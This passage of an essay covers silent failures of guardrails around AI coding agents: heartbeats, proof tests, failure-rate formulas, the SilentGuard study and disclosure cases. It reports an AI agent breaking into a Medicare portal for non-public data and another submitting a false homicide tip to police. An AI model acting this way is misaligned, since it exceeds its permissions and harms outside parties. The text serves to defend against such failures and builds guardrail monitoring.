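A status display should show what the guard has done, not what it was told to do. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, and a "guard on" label has the same weakness if it only reflects a settings file. Claude Code's `/hooks` menu lists the hooks the user has configured, which helps in finding a missing entry, but it would have listed the programmer's guard all week. A display of when the guard last checked a command and last blocked a deletion would be more useful, because both times come from real events.

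A guard with nothing to block also needs to show that it is still running. Engineers call a regular signal of this kind a heartbeat, and treat a missing one as a fault. The programmer's guard could add a line to a file for each command it checks, and a separate scheduled program could compare that file with the agent's session transcript. If the agent has run 40 commands and the guard has recorded 31, something is wrong. This comparison would also expose a hook that never starts and so can't report its own failure.

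Each heartbeat line should contain the command as the guard read it. The programmer's script still ran after losing jq, so a heartbeat without the command would have looked normal. Including the command would have produced empty lines from Thursday on. Even then, a good heartbeat shows only that the guard is reading commands, and a deliberate test is needed to show that it would block one.

An alert should travel by a route that doesn't depend on the part that failed. When a Claude Code hook blocks a command, its error text goes to the agent, which may look for another way to do the task. A hook can also return a message for the user, but only if the hook starts. It is safer to have the separate program send the alert to the programmer's phone.

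Designers should check in advance that a guardrail's failure alerts can reach someone. In Copilot's cloud version, users get no notifications, files written by hooks disappear when the job ends, and a firewall by default blocks traffic to all servers except GitHub's and Copilot's own. A guardrail there could detect its own failure, but the alert would reach nobody until an administrator opened a route for it.

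The program that monitors the heartbeat can fail too, so it should send a daily "all is well" message to an outside service that raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. Emailing the message to people works less well, because they may carry on when it stops coming, as most of the bank customers did when their security pictures were missing.

The alert should also name the action required. A notice that the hook returned code 127 is accurate, but the programmer has to look up what it means. Someone who has never seen the script can follow "Deletion guard down since 14:05. Stop the agent, install jq, and test the guard." Claude Code's notice shows only the first line of a hook's error text, so the instruction should go on that line.

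### When to release, warn or withhold

A team can't stop work at every odd sign, so it needs a rule for how strongly to react. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests such a rule in a system called SilentGuard. SilentGuard deals with a related problem, in which an online database ignores part of an agent's query and returns a plausible wrong number with no error message. Dip and colleagues found silent faults of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research services.

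Suppose an agent asks how many blood samples came from women, and the database ignores "women". SilentGuard sends two more queries, one for blood samples that did not come from women and one for all blood samples. The counts for women and not women should add up to the total. If there are 100 blood samples and the database ignores the condition both times, all three counts are 100, so the first two add up to 200 instead of 100.

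SilentGuard releases a result that passes every check and repeats the query if a check fails. After a second failure, it withholds the result if the failed check's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%, and otherwise releases it with a warning.

The estimated false-alarm rate is zero for checks like the sum above, which hold for any database that applies its filters correctly. For checks based on patterns in earlier correct replies, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of correct replies that fitted the pattern. SilentGuard would withhold a reply because of a pattern only after the pattern had held in 98 replies, and no pattern did in these experiments.

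The main test used seven openly available models, with deliberate silent faults in the database.

| What the agent received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The wrong number, with no protection | 74.0% |
| The wrong number and a warning | 70.1% |
| The same, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% (0% to 59%, depending on the model) |
| No number, because SilentGuard withheld it | 1.7% |

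On three frontier models, wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. A warning alone worked fairly well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave wrong answers 11.3% of the time, but the other two models were still wrong more than half the time.

The agents noticed the warning but gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 after a warning from an earlier version of the check, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. This is evidence about AI models, not people, but it suggests that a notice only the agent reads is weak protection.

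SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by not answering. When the database was faulty, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, though accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%. It also did worse on six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the design. Wrong answers there fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because the check could not detect some of the faults. A version that tried to repair bad results gave more correct answers in this test, but it also marked 49 wrong answers as verified. A guard that repairs itself and then reports that all is well could mislead its operator in the same way.

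The programmer can apply the same rule to whether the guard itself is working. If jq is missing, or a command has run without a matching line in the guard's file, the guard has certainly failed, and the tool should block deletions. Two weeks without a block only suggests a failure, since the agent may have run no commands that needed blocking, so it should trigger a warning and a test. If the guard has checked every command and recently passed a test, work can continue.

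### False alarms and removed guards

Every new signal can produce false alarms, which make people slower to act on correct alarms. Blocking carries a further risk because people work around controls that keep stopping them. GitHub gives "slow or noisy hooks" as a reason to use the setting that disables hooks.

Another thread on Cursor's forum, *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, shows one way such a block can happen. Earlier versions of Cursor allowed an action when a hook replied "null", but by version 3.4.17, in May 2026, Cursor treated that reply as invalid and blocked the action. The failure was visible, and the user reported it. But the user wanted Cursor to allow these actions again, and someone in more of a hurry might have deleted the hook.

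Claude Code has no switch for a single hook, so a user who wants to turn one off has to delete its entry or disable all hooks at once. Someone tired of a slow formatting script may therefore turn off the deletion guard as well. In both tools, hooks that an administrator installed as policy keep running.

On the earlier figures, a team can afford some false alarms. If the guard wrongly stops work for 15 minutes once a week, the team loses $100 each time, or $5,200 a year. That is worth paying if it prevents one 30-day silent failure every 14 years, but only if people keep the guard. If they remove it and forget about it, the damage is $2,500 a day, the same as after a silent failure.

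The objection is therefore a good reason not to block on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify failing open when the guard has clearly stopped working. A team can make blocking easier to live with by limiting it to dangerous actions, fixing the causes of false stops quickly, and offering a bypass that stays visible on the screen and expires after an hour. On these figures, that hour costs about $104 on average, while a bypass that someone has to remember to end could cost as much as the original failure.

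## Testing a quiet guardrail and working out how long a failure can hide

A heartbeat can show that the programmer's guard is reading commands, but the programmer has to try a forbidden command to find out whether the guard would block it. Engineers call this a proof test. It is routine in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection such as emergency shutdown valves. The field's main international standard is IEC 61508.

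HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains why one test is not enough. A control's own diagnostics miss some dangerous failures, and the chance that the control has such a failure grows over time until someone finds and repairs it. Regular tests limit how long a failure can stay hidden.

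### How long a guard is dead between tests

Suppose that a guard breaks at a constant rate λ and that someone tests it every T days. Right after a successful test, the guard works. After *t* more days, the chance that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives

share of time dead = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, the result is about λT/2. The guard has about a λT chance of breaking during the interval, and if it breaks, it is out of action for half the interval on average, because breaks occur halfway through on average. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* takes this approximation from IEC 61508.

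The table shows the results of the full formula for a guard that breaks once every 200 days on average (λ = 0.005 per day), which is an invented rate.

| Time between tests | Share of time dead | How long a failure stays hidden, on average | Longest it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54% | 235 days | 1 year |
| 90 days | 19.5% | 48 days | 90 days |
| 1 week | 1.7% | 3.5 days | 1 week |
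| 1 day | 0.25% | 12 hours | 1 day |

The short formula gives almost the same answers for daily and weekly tests, but it gives 22.5% for tests every 90 days and 91% for yearly tests. It is therefore safe to use only when tests are frequent compared with failures.

Engineers call the share in the second column the average probability of failure on demand, because it is also the chance that the guard isn't working when a dangerous command arrives at a random moment. The lowest of IEC 61508's four safety integrity levels requires this probability to be below 10%. A guard like this one would meet that limit if tested weekly but not if tested every 90 days. The standard also has many requirements for design and management.

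### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, every test is perfect, repair is immediate and nobody discovers the failure in any other way than by testing.

If each repair takes two days and the agent keeps running during the repair, the guard is down for about another 1% of the time (0.005 × 2). Someone knows about the failure by then, so this downtime isn't silent, and the team can avoid the risk by stopping the agent.

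The assumption about discovery matters more for agents than for chemical plants. HSE restricts the short formula to controls that face a hazard at most once a year and no more than twice per test interval. With the earlier figures of 500 commands a day and one in a thousand hazardous, the programmer's guard faces a hazard every two days on average. If the guard failed, the programmer would usually find out from missing files long before a test every 90 days revealed the failure. The formula then overstates how long the failure lasts, but the programmer loses a directory before discovering it.

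A constant failure rate suits parts that fail at random, such as sensors. Software doesn't wear out, and the programmer's guard stopped working because an update removed jq. Failures of this kind cluster around changes, so a test right after each change is especially useful. If changes cause four-fifths of the failures and the programmer tests immediately after every change, only the remaining fifth can go unnoticed until the weekly test. The guard is then out of action about 0.35% of the time instead of 1.7%. This requires knowing about every change, which is difficult with programs that update themselves.

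The team also has to estimate how often the guard fails. Passing daily tests for 200 days does not establish that a guard fails less than once in 200 days, because one that breaks once in 67 days on average would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. With weekly tests, that guard would not be working about 5% of the time. A cautious team should plan for one failure in 67 days on average until it has a longer record.

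### Choosing the interval

Frequent tests cost time, so there is a best interval. If a test costs *c* and a dead guard causes damage of *d* a day, the daily cost of testing plus the expected damage is roughly c/T + dλT/2. This is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λd))

The team in the earlier example loses $2,500 a day without a guard. If each test costs $5, the best interval is about 0.9 days, so the team should test daily. At $50 a test, the best interval is nearly three days. A rough estimate of the failure rate is usually good enough because the formula takes its square root. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

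At $5 a test, testing and expected damage together cost about $11 a day with daily tests, $44 with weekly tests and almost $490 with tests every 90 days. An automatic test at the start of each session is therefore worth the money. These figures assume that the tests are perfect.

### Faults that the test can't find

*Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of safety engineering lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains what a perfect test would require. The test conditions would have to be the same as in a real emergency, the test would have to reveal every hidden dangerous fault without introducing new ones, and the repair would have to leave the control as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen call these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes realistic enough. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) describes the idea that tests reveal every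 hidden failure as "overly optimistic for many applications".

HSE lists several reasons why tests in chemical plants miss failures. Testing some parts would destroy them, as with canisters that release powder to suppress an explosion. Other parts can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or can be tested only by exposing workers to danger. Some kinds of failure can't be tested for directly, and sometimes the test method is inadequate.

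The share of hidden dangerous failures that a test can reveal is called proof test coverage. Rausand and Lundteigen split the calculation in two. Faults that the test can reveal last until the next test, while the rest last until a complete overhaul or a real emergency. For a single control, with coverage *C* and time *T*₂ between overhauls, the dead share is about

C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λT₂/2

In one of their examples, a control fails on average once per million hours, has a yearly test that catches 80% of faults, and is overhauled every ten years. By the formula, the control is dead about 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.44% if the test caught every fault. The 20% of faults that the test misses account for more than two-thirds of the time the control is dead.

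The effect is larger for the invented guard, which fails far more often. The next table assumes that a thorough yearly review finds whatever the regular tests miss, and it uses the full exponential formula for both parts.

| Share of failures the test can reveal | Weekly tests | Daily tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Dead 1.7% of the time | Dead 0.25% of the time |
| 95% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 24% | 23% |

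With 70% coverage, moving from weekly to daily tests achieves almost nothing. The programmer would do better to improve the test.

Coverage depends on which faults occur and which of them the test can reveal. Suppose half of a guard's failures come from its script and half from the way the coding tool calls it. Running the script by hand with a sample command can reveal the script failures but not the calling failures, so the coverage is 50%. This happened to the Cursor user whose hook passed such a test but failed in real use.

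Plants also use deliberately limited tests. Closing an emergency valve completely may require a shutdown, so between full tests operators move it by perhaps 10% to 20% of its travel, which shows whether it is stuck without disturbing the process much. Engineers call this a partial stroke test. Running the script by hand is a similarly useful, quick extra check between tests of the whole path.

### What silence reveals

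The earlier odds calculation for quiet commands also works for quiet days between tests. If a working guard blocks an average of *r* commands a day, at random times, the chance that it blocks nothing for *t* days is e^(−rt). A quiet stretch of *t* days therefore multiplies the odds that the guard has failed by e^(rt).

Suppose the programmer starts with a 5% suspicion that the guard is dead, and 14 days go by without a block.

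| How often a working guard would block something | Chance that a working guard is quiet for 14 days | Chance that this guard is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.8% | 74% |
| Once a year | 96% | 5.2% |

In the first row, a working guard would have blocked about four commands in two weeks. The share of silent guards that are dead is therefore 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.018), or about 74%. In the second row, two weeks of silence is almost no evidence of whether the guard works.

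If the guard normally blocks something twice a week, the programmer would reach a 50% suspicion that it has failed after about ten quiet days. If it normally blocks something once a year, this would take almost three years. Suspicion would reach about 14%, the level at which reading every command becomes worthwhile on the earlier figures, after four days in the first case and more than a year in the second. A team can record how often each guard normally blocks something and set an alert that triggers a test when the guard has been quiet for longer than is likely if it is working.

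The alert should count commands rather than days, because a working guard also blocks nothing while the programmer is on holiday. Blocks tend to come in bursts, for instance when an agent retries the same command, so long gaps between them are more common than the calculation assumes. A new model that attempts fewer forbidden actions would also give a working guard less to block.

If a guard should fire only once a year, its silence is almost no evidence that it works, so the team has to rely on tests. Even an imperfect test is much better evidence. If the programmer thinks there is a 5% chance that the guard is broken, and it passes a test that would catch 70% of failures, that chance falls to about 1.6%.

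### Planting a forbidden action

To run a simple proof test of an agent's guardrail, the programmer can create a decoy folder outside the project, put a worthless file in it, and ask the agent to delete that exact folder. If the guardrail has failed, only the worthless file is lost. The programmer then checks the whole path from the request to the person who should hear about it, because several results can look like a pass when something has failed.

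| What to confirm | Evidence | What can look like a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried | The deletion command appears in the session transcript | The model declined to run it, so the guard had nothing to check |
| The guard blocked it | The file still exists, and the guard's own message names its path | The sandbox stopped the deletion, or the path contained a typing error |
| The log is right | A new entry has the correct command, time and outcome | An entry reads "denied" although the file is gone, as in Patchwork |
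| The alert reached someone | The person on duty reports it without prompting | The tester saw the message because they were waiting for it |
| Normal work still goes through | The agent can delete a file inside the project | The guard blocks everything because it is broken |

If the agent declines the request, the programmer can use a small test program that sends the command through the same route as the agent's commands. Typing the command into an ordinary terminal would skip the guard.

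The test has to run under the same conditions as the guard. If the agent works overnight from a scheduled job, the test should use the same computer, user account, settings and start method, and the alert should go to whoever would receive it at night. A daytime test would not reveal a hook that doesn't fire in unattended runs. The programmer should repeat the test after every change to the script, coding tool, model, operating system or permissions.

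A test can also leave the control it checks disabled. At Buncefield, staff could test the high-level switch successfully and then leave it disabled by failing to lock the lever. Anyone who changes a setting for a test should therefore change it back and run a final trial with the normal settings.

The part of the test that involves people is best run sparingly, because a planted deletion produces an alarm without a hazard, and experiments have found that false alarms make people slower to respond to real ones. The team could run the technical part every day and involve the person on duty perhaps once a month, telling them it was a test only after they have responded. None of the studies described so far tested how often a team can do this before people respond more slowly to real alarms.

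Testing a guardrail that is itself an AI model takes several trials. A monitor that normally catches 90% of planted actions will miss one in ten, so a single miss doesn't show that it has stopped working. If it is still working normally, three misses in a row would happen only once in a thousand sets of three trials. Detecting a partial decline takes more trials. If the team plants 20 different actions, a monitor with a 90% catch rate would catch 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time, while one that had slipped to 60% would catch 14 or fewer about 87% of the time.

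The test schedule can also fail silently, so the screen should show "last passed: 43 days ago" rather than just "passed". The outside service that monitors the heartbeat can monitor that date too.

### Sabotage tests in Wu's system

The personal-assistant system that Wu studied has a rule that a new guard does not count as working until it has caught a deliberate violation. Wu and the AI model Claude introduce the fault that the guard should detect, watch whether the guard fires, and then undo the fault. Through this process, which Wu calls sabotage validation, they discovered the 67 checks that had run empty code for months.

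Sabotage also exposed guards that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and found it in their own text, and tests whose sample data contained the same wrong assumption as the code. Both faults are hard to spot in a list of passed tests. Wu's system also requires checks on at least two levels for its most important rules, because searching the settings files for the right text had missed changes in behaviour. The programmer would be making the equivalent mistake by checking only that the guard is listed in the settings.

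Wu's experience supports testing software in the setting where it is deployed. Wu and Claude developed the software in a Linux environment that was more forgiving than the Mac where it ran. On the Mac, an older version of the command shell silently disabled the alarm that was meant to report a monitoring script's own errors. One day, a repair that had worked in development failed twice in production.

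Wu also asked how much the system's regular audit had helped with the first 15 incidents.

| Question about each incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Could the audit as it then stood have fully caught the fault in advance? | 0 of 15 |
| Could it have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Do the guards added afterwards block at least half of that kind of fault? | 13 of 15 |
| Did the audit miss it because nobody had thought of checking that aspect? | 12 of 15 |

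Wu concludes that audits prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. The zero is partly circular, like the near-zero for automated tests, because Wu collected only failures that had stayed silent for a while. The 13 is a judgement by the people who built the guards, and "at least half" is a generous standard. The 12 is the most useful figure for planning tests, because it suggests that running the existing checks more often would have done little about most of these failures.

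To find new kinds of failure, someone has to try things that the existing checks don't cover. Wu and Claude later tested the system with 16 deliberate faults, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The system caught all 16 only after they added guards in response to the six. A perfect score on that list now shows that the old faults can't easily return, and a team that wants to learn more has to keep adding new faults.

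Fixing a bug in one place did not prevent the same error elsewhere. Two days after Wu and Claude fixed a missing line of code, an automated tool introduced the same error in eight other places. Once they had written an automatic search of the whole project for a given kind of error, that kind did not recur. This is encouraging, but the study lasted only eight weeks.

One version of Wu's audit also caused harm. It corrected differences between the planned and actual job schedules as it found them, and a bug made it create duplicate entries three times. Wu now requires audits to be read-only.

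### Equifax's expired certificate

In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of about 148 million people from Equifax, a US credit reporting company. Equifax had a device that inspected its network traffic for malicious activity, but the device was not inspecting encrypted traffic at the time. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the digital certificate it needed to do so had expired. The device failed open, letting encrypted traffic through uninspected. If it had failed closed, the company's encrypted connections would have stopped and somebody would have investigated the same day.

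The attackers began on 13 May 2017. They ran about 9,000 database queries, reached 51 databases and sent the data out in small amounts over encrypted connections. On 29 July, an administrator found the problem during routine checks and replaced the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. The attack lasted about 76 days, according to GAO.

Official accounts differ on how long the device had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic. GAO, relying on Equifax officials, reports that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months as the time the certificate went without renewal. Part of the difference arises because GAO counts only to the start of the breach. Adding the two and a half months until the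 repair brings its figure to about 12 and a half months.

That still leaves a gap of more than six months, so the two accounts must use different expiry dates. The committee's figure probably deserves more weight, because its staff investigated for 14 months, reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees. On either account, the device was blind for about a year or longer, and most of that time was before the attack began.

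A weekly proof test over an encrypted connection would very probably have prevented that. Someone could have sent a harmless file that the device should flag and checked that an alert arrived. The same test over an unencrypted connection would probably have passed throughout, because the fault affected only encrypted traffic.

The lack of alerts might also have been evidence of the failure. If a working device would have raised even one alert a month on average about encrypted traffic, ten months without any would have multiplied the odds that it had stopped working on that traffic by about 22,000. But someone would have had to track those alerts separately to notice they were missing, because the device may have kept reporting on unencrypted traffic.

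A constant failure rate also fits this failure poorly, because anyone could have looked up the certificate's expiry date in advance. A calendar reminder would have been enough for this one certificate, but Equifax had let more than 300 expire, including 79 for monitoring important parts of its business. For an agent's guardrails, a list of expiry dates should cover certificates, access keys, licences and paid quotas.

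### What NIST asks for

Security standards contain the same idea. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies must use and other organisations can adopt. Two of its controls apply directly to silent failures, and each has blanks for the organisation to fill in.

| NIST control | What the organisation must do | How the programmer's team might fill in the blanks |
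|---|---|---|
| SI-6, Security and Privacy Function Verification | Verify that chosen functions work, at chosen times; alert chosen people if a test fails; shut down, restart or take another chosen action | Plant a forbidden deletion at every start-up and once a day; alert the person on duty; block all deletions until the guard passes |
| AU-5, Response to Audit Logging Process Failures | Alert chosen people within a chosen time if logging fails, and take chosen further action | Send an alert within five minutes if a command has no log entry, and pause the agent |

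Neither control is enough without the other. AU-5 would cover a guard's log that stopped recording, but not one like Patchwork's, which kept recording refusals that the coding tool ignored. SI-6 would catch that fault if the team checked that the file still existed. NIST includes AU-5 in its baselines for all systems but SI-6 only in the baseline for high-impact systems, so an organisation with a lower-rated system can meet its baseline without testing whether its guardrails block anything.

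An auditor should therefore read what the organisation wrote in the blanks. An organisation that writes "once a year" for SI-6 satisfies the wording, but a guard that breaks once in 200 days would be out of action for more than half of that year unless someone found the failure another way. The auditor can ask for the date and result of the last test, the faults it can reveal, and the name of the person who received the alert.

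## Telling operators about a silent failure and restoring their trust

By Tuesday afternoon, the programmer knows that the guard stopped working, but the rest of the team may not. If four colleagues use the same script and installed the same update, their guards have also stopped working. The silent period ends for each operator when that person finds out.

### What a failure notice should contain

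The programmer should therefore send the others a notice that covers six points.

| What operators need to know | Example for the deletion guard |
|---|---|
| What failed | The guard let every deletion through on computers where an update had removed jq |
| From when to when | It last blocked something on Monday. The update ran on Thursday at 14:05. The programmer repaired one computer on Tuesday at 11:20, and the others may still be unprotected |
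| What went unguarded | About 1,400 commands on the repaired computer. One directory is missing, and nobody has checked the other commands yet |
| Which other controls someone has checked | The script for protected files also needs jq and had failed. The sandbox passed a test. Nobody has tested the monitor |
| What to do now | Stop the agent, install jq, run the test, and compare your folders with Wednesday's backup |
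| How the team proved the repair | The agent tried to delete a decoy folder, and the guard blocked it |

The instruction to stop the agent should come first in the message, because some people will read only the first line. The fourth point helps keep operators from also distrusting controls that still work.

The date the failure began is often the hardest fact to establish. It helps to give the last proof that the control worked and the first evidence that it didn't, since readers need to check everything in between. The number of unguarded commands matters even after someone has found damage. Suppose one command in a thousand is hazardous. If 1,400 unguarded commands included at least one wrong deletion, the chance of two or more is about 54%, so colleagues should keep looking after they find the first missing directory.

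The first notice will usually have gaps. "Not yet known" is an acceptable entry, as long as the notice also gives the time of the next update.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant that can search and summarise a user's work email and documents. An organisation can use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to block its access to sensitive material, for example everything labelled "Confidential". In early 2026, a code error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though the labels and policies were in place. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected, but that threads in the two folders presumably included incoming messages.

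Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the dates from Microsoft's service advisory. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The advisory is dated 3 February, 13 days later. On 10 February, Microsoft wrote that it was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by its next update on 24 February.

Customers noticed the failure first. A specialist who writes for Office365ITPros learned of it only from a reader's comment, even though it had affected the writer's own organisation. The writer then labelled an email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The fix had already arrived, so the test was evidence that the policy worked in February but not that it had worked in January.

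The advisory, as quoted by TechRadar, stated clearly that Copilot Chat was "incorrectly" processing emails with a confidential label, but when the failure began was less clear. On 19 February, Office365ITPros was still asking whether the error had always existed or had been introduced by a change, and hoped Microsoft would explain this in a post-incident report. Without a start date, an administrator can't tell which weeks of Copilot use to review. The evidence that the fix worked was also fairly thin, since Microsoft cited reports from users.

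*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is reassuring about one possible harm, because it means employees could not use Copilot to read each other's private mail. But the policy was meant to keep labelled messages out of AI processing altogether. A law firm that had promised a client not to process its documents with AI would need to know which messages Copilot had summarised.

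A proof test using a confidential message in Sent Items could have caught the failure earlier. Confidential messages routinely end up in that folder, and Office365ITPros points out that such a test looks easy. The same test with a message in the inbox would have passed, so it would have missed the failure.

### An alert that Boeing knew was missing

Microsoft took 13 days to acknowledge its customers' reports. Boeing itself found the fault in the 737 MAX and took about a year to tell the airlines.

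The Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An alert called "AOA Disagree" was supposed to appear when their readings conflicted. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, but the software mistakenly linked it to a separate angle-of-attack indicator that airlines had to buy as an option. Only about a fifth had bought the indicator, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019). The alert could never appear on the other airlines' aircraft, and their pilots could have taken its absence to mean that the vanes agreed.

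Boeing's engineers found the error within several months of the first deliveries in May 2017. A company review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the fix could wait for a planned update, as PropertyCasualty360's *Boeing held off for months on disclosing fault alert on 737 MAX* (2019) reports. Boeing did not tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, until after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. In that accident, a faulty reading from one vane set off software that pushed the nose down.

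On 6 November, Boeing told operators in a bulletin that the alert worked only on aircraft with the optional indicator, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019). That was accurate, but an airline could easily have thought the alert was designed that way. Following the table above, Boeing would have told operators that the alert should have worked on every aircraft but did not, and that it had known this since 2017. Boeing explained this publicly in May 2019, after a second crash, in Ethiopia, had brought the total deaths to 346.

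An earlier notice might not have prevented either 737 Max accident. GeekWire calls it debatable whether a working alert could have done so, and notes that the Ethiopian pilots seem to have known about the sensor problem. Boeing maintained that the alert was "not necessary for the safe operation of the airplane", in a statement reproduced in Arabian Aerospace's *Boeing releases statement on 737 MAX disagree alert*. The FAA also considered the issue low risk, according to City AM's *Boeing says it knew about aircraft issue with 737 Max jets*, but thought earlier communication would have helped to reduce or eliminate confusion among operators. Even a minor fault can be worth reporting, because pilots who know that an alert is missing can compare the instruments themselves.

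### Two late notices about AI agents

In two cases from 2026, AI developers were late to notify outsiders whose websites their agents had used without permission. In both, an agent did something nobody wanted and the people affected received no signal, though neither case was simply a broken guardrail.

On 18 July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude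 AI submits a false tip...*).

The Australian case is better documented, because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past activity. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

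For up to 54 days of the delay, OpenAI apparently did not know about the incident, and better monitoring could have shortened that period. After finding out, it waited at least 29 more days, though it could have sent a notice at any time. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

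OpenAI's email was fairly informative. It described how the model had got in and what it had read, reported no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent. In the Ohio blackout, the automatic pages also went to people who did not pass them on to the control room. A sender should ask for confirmation and telephone someone if none arrives.

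### Anger at the failure and anger at the delay

The reactions to these cases contain two complaints that are easy to run together.

| Case | Reaction to the failure | Reaction to how people learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Office365ITPros questioned how Microsoft tests its software | It noted that the fault was active for a while before Microsoft accepted it |
| 737 MAX alert | The FAA considered it low risk | The FAA wanted earlier communication |
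| Philadelphia tip | The spam filter had stopped the tip | Police objected to the late detection and notice |
| Medicare portal | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" | Albanese thought the company took "way too long" and called the manner of the notice unacceptable |

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Albanese, who distinguished most clearly between the failure and the delay in reporting it. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive", but was still troubled that the agent had done something nobody asked it to do. Prompt notice would have addressed Albanese's second complaint, about the delay, but not Marles's concern. By contrast, the FAA's comments on the 737 MAX included more criticism of the delay than of the fault.

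These are public statements, and nobody measured trust. Officials may also have reasons to stress a company's delay. Australia's own security agencies had failed to detect the breach, and the government planned to investigate why. (The ABC News article dates the breach to 18 July, but the released documents and OpenAI's later apology both place it in June.)

An organisation should answer such complaints separately. It can address the first with better containment, but the second requires a deadline and a named contact.

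### Apologies, explanations and proof

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested four ways of repairing trust. Participants worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, explained, promised to do better or denied responsibility. None of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, and denials did worst.

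The timing of the message may matter as much as its content. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. An apology, a promise or an additional reason to trust the robot could each repair trust when it came as the robot asked people to follow it again, but not when it came immediately after the mistake. For a guardrail, this suggests including the result of the repair test in the notice and repeating it when the programmer next starts the agent, though this extrapolates from people deciding whether to follow a robot out of a building.

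Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, found that an apology repaired trust better when the alleged fault concerned competence, and a denial when it concerned integrity. But denial worked better only if later evidence pointed to innocence, and apology worked better if it pointed to guilt. When a safety control stops working, the team's fault is one of competence and the logs record it, so a denial would be a poor choice.

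*Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) provides the most relevant result for late notices. Participants played a repeated game in which they could trust a partner with money. After the partner behaved badly, trust recovered if a series of trustworthy actions followed, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. When the partner had also deceived participants, their trust never fully recovered during the game, even with a promise, an apology and consistent good behaviour.

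A late notice isn't necessarily deception, and the players were judging people rather than software, but operators who learn that a vendor knew about the failure for months may well feel deceived. The vendor then has to restore trust in itself as well as in the control, and a successful test helps only with trust in the control.

All four experiments were short compared with months of daily work, so they don't show how long an apology's effect lasts. The evidence is strongest for demonstrating reliability. In the game, a series of good actions rebuilt trust. Repeated proof tests of a repaired guard can provide such a series, and the programmer can see each result.

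### Whether disclosure does more harm than good

A vendor might object, with some reason, that telling operators about a repaired failure lowers their trust in a control that now works. If a notice leads ten programmers to each spend 42 minutes a day reading every command for a working week, the team loses 35 hours. Some of them may also start to doubt controls that never failed.

Operators' trust in a control should match how dependable it is, so it should fall when they learn that the control can fail without a signal. If they aren't told about the failure, they also can't look for files that went missing during it, or restore them before the backups expire.

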